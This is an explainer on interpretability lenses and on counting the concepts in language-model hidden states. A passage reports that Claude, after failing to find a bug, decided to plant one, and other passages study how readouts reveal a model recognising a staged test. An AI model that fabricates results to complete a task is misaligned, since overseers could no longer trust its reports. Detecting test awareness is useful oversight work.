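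The first third of the model may look noisy because the early hidden states contain nothing that could be put into words, or because the J-lens can't read what they contain. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the model itself changes at the lower boundary. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't merely an artefact of the method.

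The layers before the change at 38 percent can still hold readable concepts. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* introduces a variant of the J-lens that reads these layers better in several open models. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the end of the model, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens simplifies the backward calculation, for example by treating the normalisation factor as a constant. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" after the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. After "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

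These early words could be associations that the model never uses. To test this, the R-lens team removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden states and measured how much accuracy fell on two-step questions. Removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens directions in nearly all the models, which suggests that the R-lens had found something the models rely on. In the smallest models, however, the R-lens was no better than the J-lens at finding concepts. A J-lens count of zero in the early layers of a large model therefore does not prove that no concepts are active there.

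The range of readable layers also varies between models, as does the gap between lenses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. When one model was prompted to think of a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word throughout, though weakly, and the J-lens mainly made it stand out more. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, fixes the depth in advance and takes its readouts two-thirds of the way through every model.

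### Testing lenses on known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered two-step facts, translation, arithmetic, rhyme, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. A lens counted as recovering a concept if it ranked the concept among its top k tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined the results for different values of k into one score.

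The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and evoked ideas, but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the rhymes and the evoked ideas. When the researchers instead measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the model.

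On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. This makes it less likely that the J-lens merely finds words associated with the right ones.

The recovery test is inadequate for counting concepts because it checks whether one expected word is on the list, but not whether the other words belong there. A lens that ranks "Mars" first, followed by nine irrelevant tokens, gets a perfect score, but a count based on its top ten would be badly wrong. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and calls for more data on how often they occur.

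Nanda also tried to replicate parts of the study with colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They had to write new prompts to suit a weaker model, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the originals. The translation and spelling tests replicated. They judged that the test with evoked ideas did too, and attributed its low scores to their dataset, which accepted only one answer per passage. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or the model's limits. The "nine" to "seven" sequence may therefore not appear in every model that can do the sum.

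On GPT-2 the J-lens did much worse. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an apparent success that came from filler such as commas and spaces. The lens ranked only nine different tokens first across 60 prompts. Refitting it without the first 32 positions of each text improved its median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but that was still about a hundred times worse than the logit lens.

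### What each lens costs

The logit lens needs no fitting, while the tuned lens needs a training run to fit a map for each layer. Fitting the J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the hidden state. With ten prompts and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, that is 40,000 backward passes, though many of them can run together. Once J is fitted, reading a hidden state with the J-lens takes only one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens.

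Ten prompts may be enough to fit a J-lens, since the one fitted to Sonnet 4.5 with ten already outperformed the other two lenses, and more prompts helped modestly. Nanda's team used 25 for its main replication. To test the method at scale, the team also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using only four prompts, which took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. Researchers can also download fitted lenses, such as the J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

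The J-lens still depends on a corpus, since a different set of prompts gives a different average. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the kind of text and leaving out certain positions, and found no meaningful improvement for Sonnet 4.5. But in GPT-2, leaving out the first positions improved the median rank twentyfold. Anyone who fits a lens to a new model should therefore test it on concepts known to be present before using it to find unknown ones.

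### The Geometric Lens and the missing ground truth

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) object to this dependence on outside material. They point out that the tuned lens depends on its training data and the J-lens on its prompts. When two lenses disagree about a hidden state, there is no agreed ground truth to show which is right. Confirming that a lens is right would require already knowing what the state means.

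Ma and Wolfinger propose to read a hidden state's meaning from the model's own geometry. In their account, each layer's space is divided into regions, and each region leads to one output token if no information arrives from other positions in the text. Their Geometric Lens finds the region by running the hidden state through the model's remaining layers with that outside information removed. In the general formula, M(h) is the result of this run. The lens needs no training or corpus.

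Ma and Wolfinger take their examples from Phi-2, a small open model. One prompt described a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. The model answered "Lyon", but the Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" first at a middle layer. No other lens they tried ranked it first at any layer. They read this as a sign that the model had considered the correct answer, but acknowledge that the lens won't recover the correct token for every model and prompt.

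The Geometric Lens prevents the later layers from using the misleading part of the prompt, so "Paris" may be what the reduced model would output rather than an answer the intact model represented. The derivation also assumes a simplified network, without normalisation and with piecewise-linear activation functions. The method gives a unique answer for each hidden state, but that answer is not necessarily correct. It also helps little with counting, because a state that lies in one region gets one token as its label, even if it holds several ideas.

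Known intermediate steps provide a partial ground truth. If answering a question requires working out "Mars", and removing the "Mars" direction disrupts the answer, there is good reason to think the lens has found a concept the model uses. This isn't evidence about the other tokens in the readout, for which no one knows the right answer in advance.

### What a ranked list means

A high rank in a J-lens readout means that the hidden state favours a token more than it favours most others, on average across contexts. It doesn't mean that the model is about to output it. At "ook", for example, the model wrote "edly" next, not "seven".

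A high rank also doesn't mean that the model is using the concept for its current task. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts both when Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language of a Spanish passage and when it only had to continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states changed the model's answer to "French" in the first task, but in the second it kept writing in Spanish.

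A token can also change rank while its own score stays the same. If "nine" leads the list with a score of 5, it drops to second place when "seven" reaches 6. Vector length also affects rank, because an inner product grows with the length of both vectors. If the hidden state has length 1, a token whose vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the state scores 0.6, and it outranks a token with length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Nanda raises the possibility that English words rank so high when a model is working in another language because their unembedding vectors are longer.

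Finally, a ranking has no built-in cutoff, so a top-10 list has ten entries even in the first third of the model, where the J-lens returns mostly noise. Softmax probabilities help somewhat, since a top token at 0.54 stands out from the rest and one at 0.001 hardly does, but they don't determine where the list should end. That requires a stopping rule based on the hidden state itself, such as stopping when adding another token's direction no longer improves a reconstruction of the state by more than expected from chance.

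## Turning a list of tokens into a number

Sparse decomposition, which rebuilds a hidden state from a few J-lens vectors, avoids much of the double counting that similar tokens cause in a top-10 list. The resulting count depends on how one chooses the vectors and when one stops adding them.

### Choosing vectors one at a time

There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 vectors from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so no computer can compare them all. Matching pursuit chooses one vector at a time instead. It keeps a remainder, r, which starts as the whole hidden state:

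1. Take the inner product of r with every J-lens vector, after scaling each vector to length 1.
2. Pick the vector with the highest score.
3. Add that score to the vector's weight, and subtract the score times the vector from r.
4. Return to step 1 with the new remainder, until a stopping rule ends the process.

For example, let "fake" and "fraud" be vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, and let "ocean" be perpendicular to both. The hidden state is 2 × fake + 1 × ocean.

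| Remainder | Score of "fake" | Score of "fraud" | Score of "ocean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| After subtracting 2 × fake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After subtracting 1 × ocean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A top-2 list of the raw scores contains "fake" and "fraud". But the 1.6 for "fraud" comes entirely from its overlap with "fake" (0.8 × 2), and it vanishes once the pursuit subtracts "fake". The decomposition contains "fake" and "ocean" and reproduces the state exactly.

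### Refitting the weights

Matching pursuit can pick the right vectors but give them the wrong weights. If the state is 2 × fake + 1 × fraud, the score of "fake" is 2.8, because the fraud component adds 0.8 to it. Matching pursuit gives "fake" the full 2.8, which leaves a score of only 0.36 for "fraud".

The remedy is to refit all the chosen weights after every pick, so that together they leave the smallest possible remainder. In this case, refitting gives the correct weights of 2 and 1. Solving for the best weights exactly is slow when one has to do it for every token position and layer. Gradient pursuit approximates the solution by adjusting all the chosen weights at once:

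w ← w + α·Vᵀr

Here w lists the weights, the columns of V are the chosen vectors, and α is the step size. Each weight changes in proportion to how well its vector matches the remainder. Repeated steps bring the weights in the example towards 2 and 1.

Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit with non-negative weights. If negative weights were allowed, the method could represent a state as "fraud" minus some "fake", which is hard to read as a list of what the state contains. They use the name J-space for the set of states that can be written as non-negative weighted sums of at most k vectors, so its extent depends on k. They describe the choice of k as somewhat arbitrary and use 16 in one experiment and 25 in another.

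In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid found no released code for this step and wrote their own version. It refits the weights after picking each vector, sets negative weights to zero, and stops at 50 vectors or when no vector has a positive score.

### Errors from choosing greedily

Decomposition can overcount, but it can also undercount because a pursuit is greedy. It takes the best single vector at each step, even if a different choice would give a better combination later. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "shark" pointed along 0.6 × fish + 0.8 × ocean. If a model stored "fish" and "ocean" as two separate contents with those strengths, the pursuit would pick "shark" first and stop with a count of one instead of two.

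The pursuit can also select tokens that are related to the right one but wrong. Gurnee and colleagues decomposed the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The pursuit selected the vector for 21, the first intermediate result, but also those for "twent", "26" and "29". They attribute such errors to concepts that are still forming, in which case the pursuit may find a correlated token first and the right one only a few layers later. In their diagram of the calculation, they grouped all four tokens into one item, whereas an automatic count across those layers would give four.

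### How the figure of 25 arose

A pursuit needs a stopping rule because almost any extra vector, even a random one, shortens the remainder a little. Among 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, the one that best matches a given state has a cosine of about 0.07 with it, and so explains about 0.5 percent of its squared length.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore compare the J-lens vectors with a set of random directions of the same size. At each position and layer, they find the point at which one more J-lens vector improves the reconstruction by less than one more random direction does. The number of vectors up to that point is the occupancy. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

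| Vector added | Improvement from the J-lens vector | Improvement from the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Second | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Third | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Fourth | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The occupancy of this state is three. The fourth J-lens vector still improves the reconstruction, but by less than chance would.

In Claude, median occupancy over token positions was close to zero through the first third of the layers, then rose to a plateau of around 25 across the workspace layers. The rise began at about the same depth as the other changes that mark the start of those layers. Occupancy varies with context, and half the positions have a higher occupancy than the median, so 25 is not a limit.

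Gurnee and colleagues caution that active vectors need not be separate ideas, but this is easy to overlook. For example, Wang and Reid compare their results with "~25 words" in the original study, although the 25 came from counting vectors.

### How good is the random control?

The occupancy depends on how much a random direction is expected to explain. A single random direction in 4,000 dimensions explains on average 1/4,000, or 0.025 percent, of a state's squared length. The best of 100,000 such directions explains about twenty times as much. Gurnee and colleagues describe their control only as a random set of the same size, which could mean the same number of candidates to choose from or the same number of directions in the sum.

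Rough arithmetic on an open model suggests that the choice of threshold could greatly change the count. In Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found that 50 J-lens vectors explained 4.3 percent of the variance on average, and that the first 25 accounted for 91 percent of that. The first 25 therefore explained about 0.16 percent each and the next 25 about 0.016 percent each. If the threshold is the variance explained by the best of 100,000 random directions, even the average vector among the first 25 is below it. If the threshold is the variance explained by a single random direction, the average vector among the first 25 easily exceeds it, but the average among the next 25 does not. These averages can't give an occupancy for Qwen, but they show that the same decomposition could produce a count close to 0 or around 25.

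Random directions also don't form clusters of near-duplicates, as the J-lens vectors for "cat", "Cat" and "cats" do. If 100,000 tokens came in clusters of ten near-duplicates, there would be only about 10,000 distinct directions. The best chance match would then explain a little under 0.4 percent of a state instead of 0.5 percent. A control without clusters would therefore set the threshold too high for this vocabulary, making the count too low.

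Another difference could instead make the count too high. If hidden states vary mostly along certain dimensions and J-lens vectors lean towards the same ones, even irrelevant tokens will fit better than random directions.

A randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors would control for clustering. Applying the same rotation to every vector preserves all lengths and cosines, so "fake" and "fraud" still have a cosine of 0.8, but neither vector points at its original content. Gurnee and colleagues used such a copy to look for attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) that specialise in passing on J-space content. Using it for occupancy as well would test whether clustering affects the figure of 25.

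Rotation wouldn't remove the advantage a vector gets from pointing towards the dimensions where states vary most. Removing it would require random directions with a matching spread, which Gurnee and colleagues used as a baseline in their analysis of sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect control would only show that a vector fits better than chance, not that it represents a separate concept.

### What the 25 vectors account for

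Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of the hidden state's variance the active vectors explain. At five workspace layers, they set the number of vectors to the median occupancy and compared the result with the random control. The variance explained by the J-lens vectors never exceeded the control's by more than 10 percentage points.

A reconstruction that captures 10 percent of a state's squared length has a cosine of only about 0.32 with the state. Most of the hidden state at that position is therefore outside the sum, so an occupancy of 25 counts only the contents that single-token vectors can describe, not everything in the state.

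A small share of the variance can strongly affect what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's hidden state just before it answered prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept. They subtracted the average for other concepts to get a vector for each one, then split that vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But when Claude had to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into its top five outputs on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so on 5 percent.

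This makes variance an awkward basis for counting. The stopping rule counts a vector if it explains enough of the state's length, but a concept can affect the answer while explaining very little. For example, a weakly represented possibility that a scene is staged could fall below the chance level and go uncounted, even if it changes what the model does.

### Two ways to count the same states

Wang and Reid compared decomposition with a simpler readout, the eight tokens that the J-lens ranks highest. They ran both on the same hidden states from Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Ouro passes its states through 48 layers four times. In these experiments, Huginn passed its states through a four-layer core 16 times.

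The two methods picked substantially different tokens. Averaged over positions and layers, 7 to 24 percent of all the tokens on either list appeared on both, depending on the model. Some of this gap may come from list length, since a list of eight and a list of 25 can overlap by at most 32 percent on this measure. Between 30 and 37 percent of the top-8 lists contained two tokens that differed only in capitalisation or a plural ending, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the decompositions. Decomposition clearly removes spelling variants, but this comparison doesn't cover synonyms, so pairs such as "fake" and "fraud" may remain.

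For their main counts, Wang and Reid included a token if it was among the first 25 picks and its weight was at least 5 percent of the state's length. They did not use a random control to decide when to stop. They then followed groups of tokens through the model and added up their appearances across positions and layers. These totals measure how often particular words appear, so they can't be used to test the figure of 25.

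The totals varied a lot with the method, but many comparisons made with one method also held with another. For example, Ouro correctly answered "lira" to a riddle asking which currency a boot-shaped country used before 2002. In the decomposition, "Italy" rose from 177 appearances to 390 over the model's loops, while the wrong answer "euro" fell from 259 to 188. In the top-8 lists, "Italy" rose from 199 to 584 and "euro" fell from 679 to 508. Both methods show the model shifting towards the right country, although the top-8 lists contain more than twice as many appearances of "euro".

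Two findings from the top-8 lists did not survive. The first came from a question about what the largest land animal eats. Wang and Reid compared words that Qwen wrote in its answer with related words that appeared only in the readouts, such as "food" and "tree":

| Method | Part of Qwen | Unwritten words | Written words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-8 list | Middle layers | 1,076 | 1,116 | 0.96 |
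| Top-8 list | Last layers | 56 | 231 | 0.24 |
| Decomposition | Middle layers | 42 | 326 | 0.13 |
| Decomposition | Last layers | 37 | 112 | 0.33 |

The top-8 lists show a fourfold decline in unwritten words relative to written ones, but decomposition shows no such decline. The change in the lists looks as if the model were dropping alternatives before it answers, but Wang and Reid attribute it to competition for the eight places, in which the written words gain strength and push others off the list even if those are still in the state.

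The other finding, on Ouro, was that the top-8 lists in each loop contained more of the tracked words in total inside a band of middle layers than outside it. With decomposition, the band had more appearances only per layer. In the last loop, it averaged 22.3 appearances per layer, against 16.6 elsewhere. But the band has 17 layers and the rest of the loop has 30, so the totals were about 379 inside and 498 outside.

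Decomposition also has arbitrary settings. Greedy pursuit nearly always finds something to select, so in Qwen's early layers it filled its list with tokens of negligible weight. The unwritten words were absent from the layers below the 20th only because of the 5 percent threshold. That threshold is strict for Qwen. If 25 perpendicular vectors of equal weight explain 3.9 percent of a state, each has a weight of about 4 percent of the state's length, so none is counted. When Wang and Reid applied the method to lists of words, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 percent cut the number of words found in Qwen from 1.9 to 0.1.

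There was also no natural stopping point. In Ouro, 25 vectors explained 78 percent of what 50 did, and in Huginn only 63 percent. Wang and Reid therefore call the limit of 25 a convention for these two models. The random control in the Claude study at least gives a reason to stop at a particular point, which a fixed limit does not.

### Distance from the lens's target

The J-lens measures a layer's effect on a later target layer, averaged over prompts. The further the layer is from the target, the more this effect varies from prompt to prompt, and the more of it cancels out in the average. A count can therefore rise with depth simply because deeper layers are closer to the target.

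Wang and Reid ran into this problem with Huginn, where a lens reads reliably only within about two passes of its target. They first used four lenses, with targets after passes 4, 8, 12 and 16. The number of tracked words rose steadily with depth, as if the model were accumulating content. When they added twelve more lenses, so that every pass had its own target, the rise disappeared.

They compared the two arrangements using only the top-8 lists. On the question about the largest land animal, the total rose from 638 appearances to 1,622, and the number of layers with no appearances fell from 32 to zero, although the model had run the same computation in both cases. Decomposition with the full set of lenses also gave a fairly level count through most of the model, at 31 to 44 appearances per pass. The count was only 5 at the start and jumped to 92 just before the output. A small sawtooth remained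 because the count still rose within each pass as the layers approached the next target.

The occupancy of Claude could have a similar problem, since the lenses for all its layers share one target near the end of the model. Early layers are far from that target, which may contribute to the near-zero occupancy in the first third of the model, where the R-lens produced readable words in other models. Distance is less likely to explain the plateau between 38 and 92 percent of the depth, because the occupancy stays about the same there while the layers get steadily closer to the target. Distance could explain this only if the true number of active vectors fell at just the rate needed to hide its effect.

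### Counting with sparse autoencoders

A decomposition can use sets of directions other than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues formally define two sets as close if the sets approximate the model's states about equally well, even if they share no vectors. Two sets that are close in this sense can still give different counts.

Because sparse autoencoders learn their directions, usually called features, they can represent contents that have no single-token name. Their method of decomposition is also different. Where a pursuit picks one direction at a time, an autoencoder calculates all its weights in a single step:

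z = ReLU(TopK(W(h − b))), h ≈ D·z + b

The matrix W gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the k largest scores, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The columns of D are the features' directions, and b is an offset. W and D are learned in training.

In this design, the researcher sets the count. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) mostly used k = 32, so up to 32 features were active whatever the text. With that setting, the autoencoders explained 89 to 92 percent of the variance in five small models from the Pythia family, whereas about 25 J-lens vectors capture only a small fraction of a state in another model. The models differ, but so does the purpose of the directions. The autoencoders' features were trained to reconstruct the state, while J-lens vectors are derived from effects on the model's output.

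Other designs let the number of active features vary from state to state, but training still sets the typical level. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. The one with about 16,000 features had 116 active, and the one with about 65,000 had 93. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the autoencoders.

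Many active features have little to do with ideas. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the features they examined from Claude did not align with any small set of J-lens vectors, including features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for section headers in academic papers. The features that did align, excluding those that merely promote the next token, peaked at about 15 percent of the full set. Counting all active features would therefore mix features like these citation and header features with those that represent the topics of the text.

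Larger dictionaries also tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for sharks, while a larger one has separate features for sharks in the wild, in films and as food. Splitting increases the repertoire, but its effect on the count for one state depends on the text. A passage about wild sharks might activate one feature in either dictionary, but one about filming wild sharks might activate one feature in the small dictionary and two in the large one. A large dictionary can also lower the count if it has a single feature for a common combination, such as sharks and the sea.

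Fereidouni and colleagues found a pattern that fits splitting, although they did not trace individual features from one autoencoder to the other. For each concept in a dataset, they took the 80 units with the highest average activity and measured how many of these units the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent among the model's own neurons and 18 percent in the smaller autoencoder. The larger autoencoder had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets. Its features were more specific, but fewer of them were active at a time, so more specific features do not necessarily produce a higher count.

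### Counting across layers

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, and matching the features of one layer to those of the next is difficult. If a model represents "shark" across ten layers, adding up the active features may count that concept ten times.

Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the hidden states from every layer of a model so that they could follow features from layer to layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, features appeared at many different layers, but for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer. Features stayed active across more layers in larger models, where hidden states at neighbouring layers are more alike.

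In small models, adding up the layers counts the same feature repeatedly less often than one might expect. But different features may still represent the same concept. If one feature represents "shark" at layer 10 and another represents it at layer 11, they are separate entries in the dictionary, so removing duplicates still leaves a count of two. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for coordinates that shift between layers by first passing the states through a tuned lens, and the overall pattern remained.

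One of their models has 24 layers, so with 32 active features per layer there are 768 active entries at a single token position. Those entries could represent as few as 32 different features, if the same ones stayed active in every layer, or as many as 768, if none repeated. The figure of 25 for Claude applies to one layer at a time, so repeats across layers don't affect it, but we also can't use it to work out how many different vectors are active across all the workspace layers.

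## Why one idea appears as many tokens, and how to group them

The number of J-lens vectors active in a hidden state can exceed the number of ideas it holds, because several tokens may express the same idea. A list in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example to work with. It has 28 tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues chose because they clearly express one recognition: that the scenario in the text is artificial. They took them from the 20 highest-ranked tokens at each layer and position of six related prompts, so the 28 need not all have been active in any one state. Sorted into word families, they are:

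| Word family | Tokens |
|---|---|
| fake | fake, fak, faker |
| fiction | fictional, fict |
| scenario | scenario, scenarios |
| artificial | artificial, artific |
| benchmark | benchmark, bench |
| experiment | experiment, experiments, experimental, experi |
| simulate | simulation, simulate, simulator, simul |
| mock | mock, Mock |
| seven families with one token each | hypoth, fals, dummy, sham, evalu, synth, testing |

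### Variants, fragments and translations

Some of the 28 are different ways of writing one word. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from common strings of characters, not from meanings, so "mock" and "Mock" are separate tokens. A leading space can also change how a word is split. In the Qwen3-VL models, for example, "bicycle" is one token with a space before it but splits into "b" and "icycle" without one (Huang and Wang, 2026, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*).

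The remedy is to normalise the list before counting, by replacing every variant with one standard form. Ignoring capitals reduces the 28 tokens to 27, and ignoring plurals reduces them to 25. Attaching fragments such as "fak" to a longer word on the list leaves 19. Merging derived words such as "simulate" and "simulator" leaves the 15 families in the table.

The later steps are riskier than the earlier ones. "Experi" is the start of "experience" as well as "experiment", "simul" is the start of "simultaneous", and "sham" could be the start of "shampoo". On this list, the other tokens make the intended reading fairly clear, but "experi" would be ambiguous if it were the only token of its kind in a readout.

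Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, merge only different spellings of the same word, which is the safest kind of grouping. They use logit-lens scores to predict whether a statement is true. They average the scores for six spellings of "True" (capitalised, all capitals and lower case, each with and without a leading space), but keep "True", "Yes" and "Correct" as separate groups so that they can follow each word through the layers. With three negative groups as well, this gives six numbers per layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small classifier using the numbers from layers 0 to 20 judged 90.7 percent of the statements correctly, against 90.5 percent for one using a full hidden state of 4,096 numbers. On the other five models, it was less accurate than the hidden-state classifier, by up to 2 percentage points. For this task, reducing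 the states to a few normalised words lost little accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show whether merging "True" with "Yes" would also have been safe.

Averaging the scores in a group is less suitable for counting than taking the highest score, because a word that is clearly present may average below the cutoff. If one spelling scores 9 and the other five each score 3, the average is 4.

In at least some models, the variants of an idea include translations. When Claude read the fabricated search results described earlier, the readout contained both the English word "fake" and the Chinese character for it. Gurnee and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature for numerical limits whose highest-ranked tokens included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". A feature is a single direction, so this is good evidence that one direction can produce several tokens in more than one language.

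We can't assume that every model shares concepts between languages. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, clustered hidden states from English and Mandarin text and checked whether translated sentences fell into the same clusters. Sharing was strongest in the Qwen models, weaker in Llama and absent in GPT-2. Merging translations would therefore be reasonable for Qwen but have no basis in GPT-2.

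### Synonyms

Normalising doesn't merge "fake", "false" and "sham", which are different words with similar meanings. Merging them requires a measure of similarity, which can come from how people use the words or from the model's own vectors.

Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, used the first approach to build a vocabulary of 9,061 concepts. Their aim was to train language models to give credit to any word with the right meaning, and not only to the word that happened to come next. They built the vocabulary in four steps:

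1. They collected up to 25 example sentences for each noun, verb and adjective from educational web pages.
2. Two language models and the dictionary WordNet proposed replacements for the word, and a third language model kept the ones that fitted the sentence.
3. They sorted the replacement sets for each word into senses. Two sets belonged together if their Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two sizes, was at least 0.15.
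4. They merged senses of different words if the senses had at least two words in common and those made up at least a third of all the words in either.

One resulting concept, number 1450, contains "safety", "protection" and "security". But whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. In a sentence about practising sun safety, the judging model accepted "protection", "prevention" and "care" as replacements and rejected "security". Across 25 sentences containing "safety", it accepted "security" in 22 and "care" in two. A fixed list of synonyms would merge "safety" and "security" in every sentence, including the one about sun safety.

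A word can also belong to many concepts. The token "safety" belongs to nine and "protection" to 22. Before training, one model gave each word about a 32 percent probability of coming next in the sun sentence. Dividing each word's probability evenly among its concepts left concept 1450, which contains both words, with only 5.2 percent. Counting concepts this way would be worse than not grouping tokens, because two tokens could activate as many as 30 concepts.

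For each word in the text, Zheng and Shani's training target favours the concept that contains the most accepted synonyms. One could group a readout's tokens in a similar way, by finding the concept that covers the most tokens on the list, setting those tokens aside, and repeating the process with the rest.

Here is one way to sort the 15 word families by meaning:

| Shared meaning | Word families |
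|---|---|
| not genuine | fake, false, sham, dummy, mock, artificial, synthetic |
| imagined | fiction, hypothetical, scenario, simulate |
| a test | benchmark, experiment, evaluate, testing |

Someone else might group "simulate" with the tests, and perhaps "mock" too, since schools hold mock exams. People could reasonably divide the list into two, three or four groups, but 15 would be hard to justify.

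### Attributes of one object

The three remaining groups aren't synonyms, because a novel is fiction but not a test, and a school exam is a test but isn't fake. A staged scenario is all three. The model might represent "staged test" as one idea with three facets or as three separate judgements that happen to be true together.

Words associated with a shark, such as "fish", "ocean" and "swimming", could also count as one concept or several, and they can't be merged using a thesaurus because they aren't synonyms. Merging attributes only if they vary together across many contexts solves this.

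Some of the 28 tokens appear in other contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found "fictional" high in the readouts when Claude was playing a character, at the token that opens its reply. In another case, Claude had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one. The readout at the word "add" contained "fake", which described what Claude was about to do, not its situation. To find out whether the tokens belong to one idea, one could check whether "benchmark" and "testing" also rise in these contexts. If they stay low while "fictional" or "fake" is high, fiction and testing are separate ideas that coincide in staged scenarios.

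### Why the vectors of different tokens overlap

Even tokens that the model distinguishes can have similar J-lens vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that explains why. The lens uses a matrix J, the averaged Jacobian, to predict the final state from an intermediate one. Like any matrix, J is a sum of response modes, where mode i has an input direction aᵢ, an output direction bᵢ and a strength σᵢ. If the intermediate state contains one unit of aᵢ, the predicted final state contains σᵢ units of bᵢ.

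Leaving aside the normalisation weights, the J-lens vector d of a token with unembedding vector u is

d = σ₁(b₁·u)a₁ + σ₂(b₂·u)a₂ + …

Every token's vector is therefore a mixture of the same input directions, and only the proportions differ between tokens. A strong mode adds a lot to the vector of every token whose unembedding vector has a component along that mode's output direction.

This effect can be large. Suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and the unembedding vectors of "fake" and "fraud" have components (1, 1) and (1, −1) along the two output directions. These vectors are perpendicular, because their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying each component by its mode's strength gives the J-lens vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.8. They overlap heavily because both depend mostly on the first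 mode.

A mode is strong in the average if a small change along its input direction has a large effect that stays steady over the following token positions and is similar in different texts. Effects that change direction from one position or text to the next mostly cancel out. Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random directions on these properties. The scores fell off most steeply in the largest model they discuss by name, Qwen3-14B. If only a few modes are strong in that model, its token vectors should overlap more, but the formula alone doesn't give the size of the overlap.

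The overlap also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how many dimensions it takes to capture most of the variation among all the J-lens vectors. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small share of the available dimensions was enough. The share rose sharply at the start of the workspace layers, where the vectors spread out over most of the space. It was lower in the first half of those layers than in the second, so the vectors for two tokens may be more similar at 40 percent of the model's depth than at 80 percent.

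It isn't safe to take the similarities from the unembedding matrix instead, even though that would need only one calculation for the whole model. At the start of the workspace layers, a token's J-lens vector is almost perpendicular to its logit-lens vector, and the cosine between them rises to about 0.7 over the next 20 percentage points of depth.

### Why decomposition doesn't merge facets

Sparse decomposition removes tokens that add nothing to a reconstruction, which deals with most spelling variants. It can't merge two tokens that each add something. Suppose the model represents deceit along a direction halfway between "fake" and "fraud", whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Their sum has length √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) = √3.6, or about 1.9. A state of length 1 in that direction is therefore

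h = (fake + fraud) / √3.6 = 0.53 × fake + 0.53 × fraud

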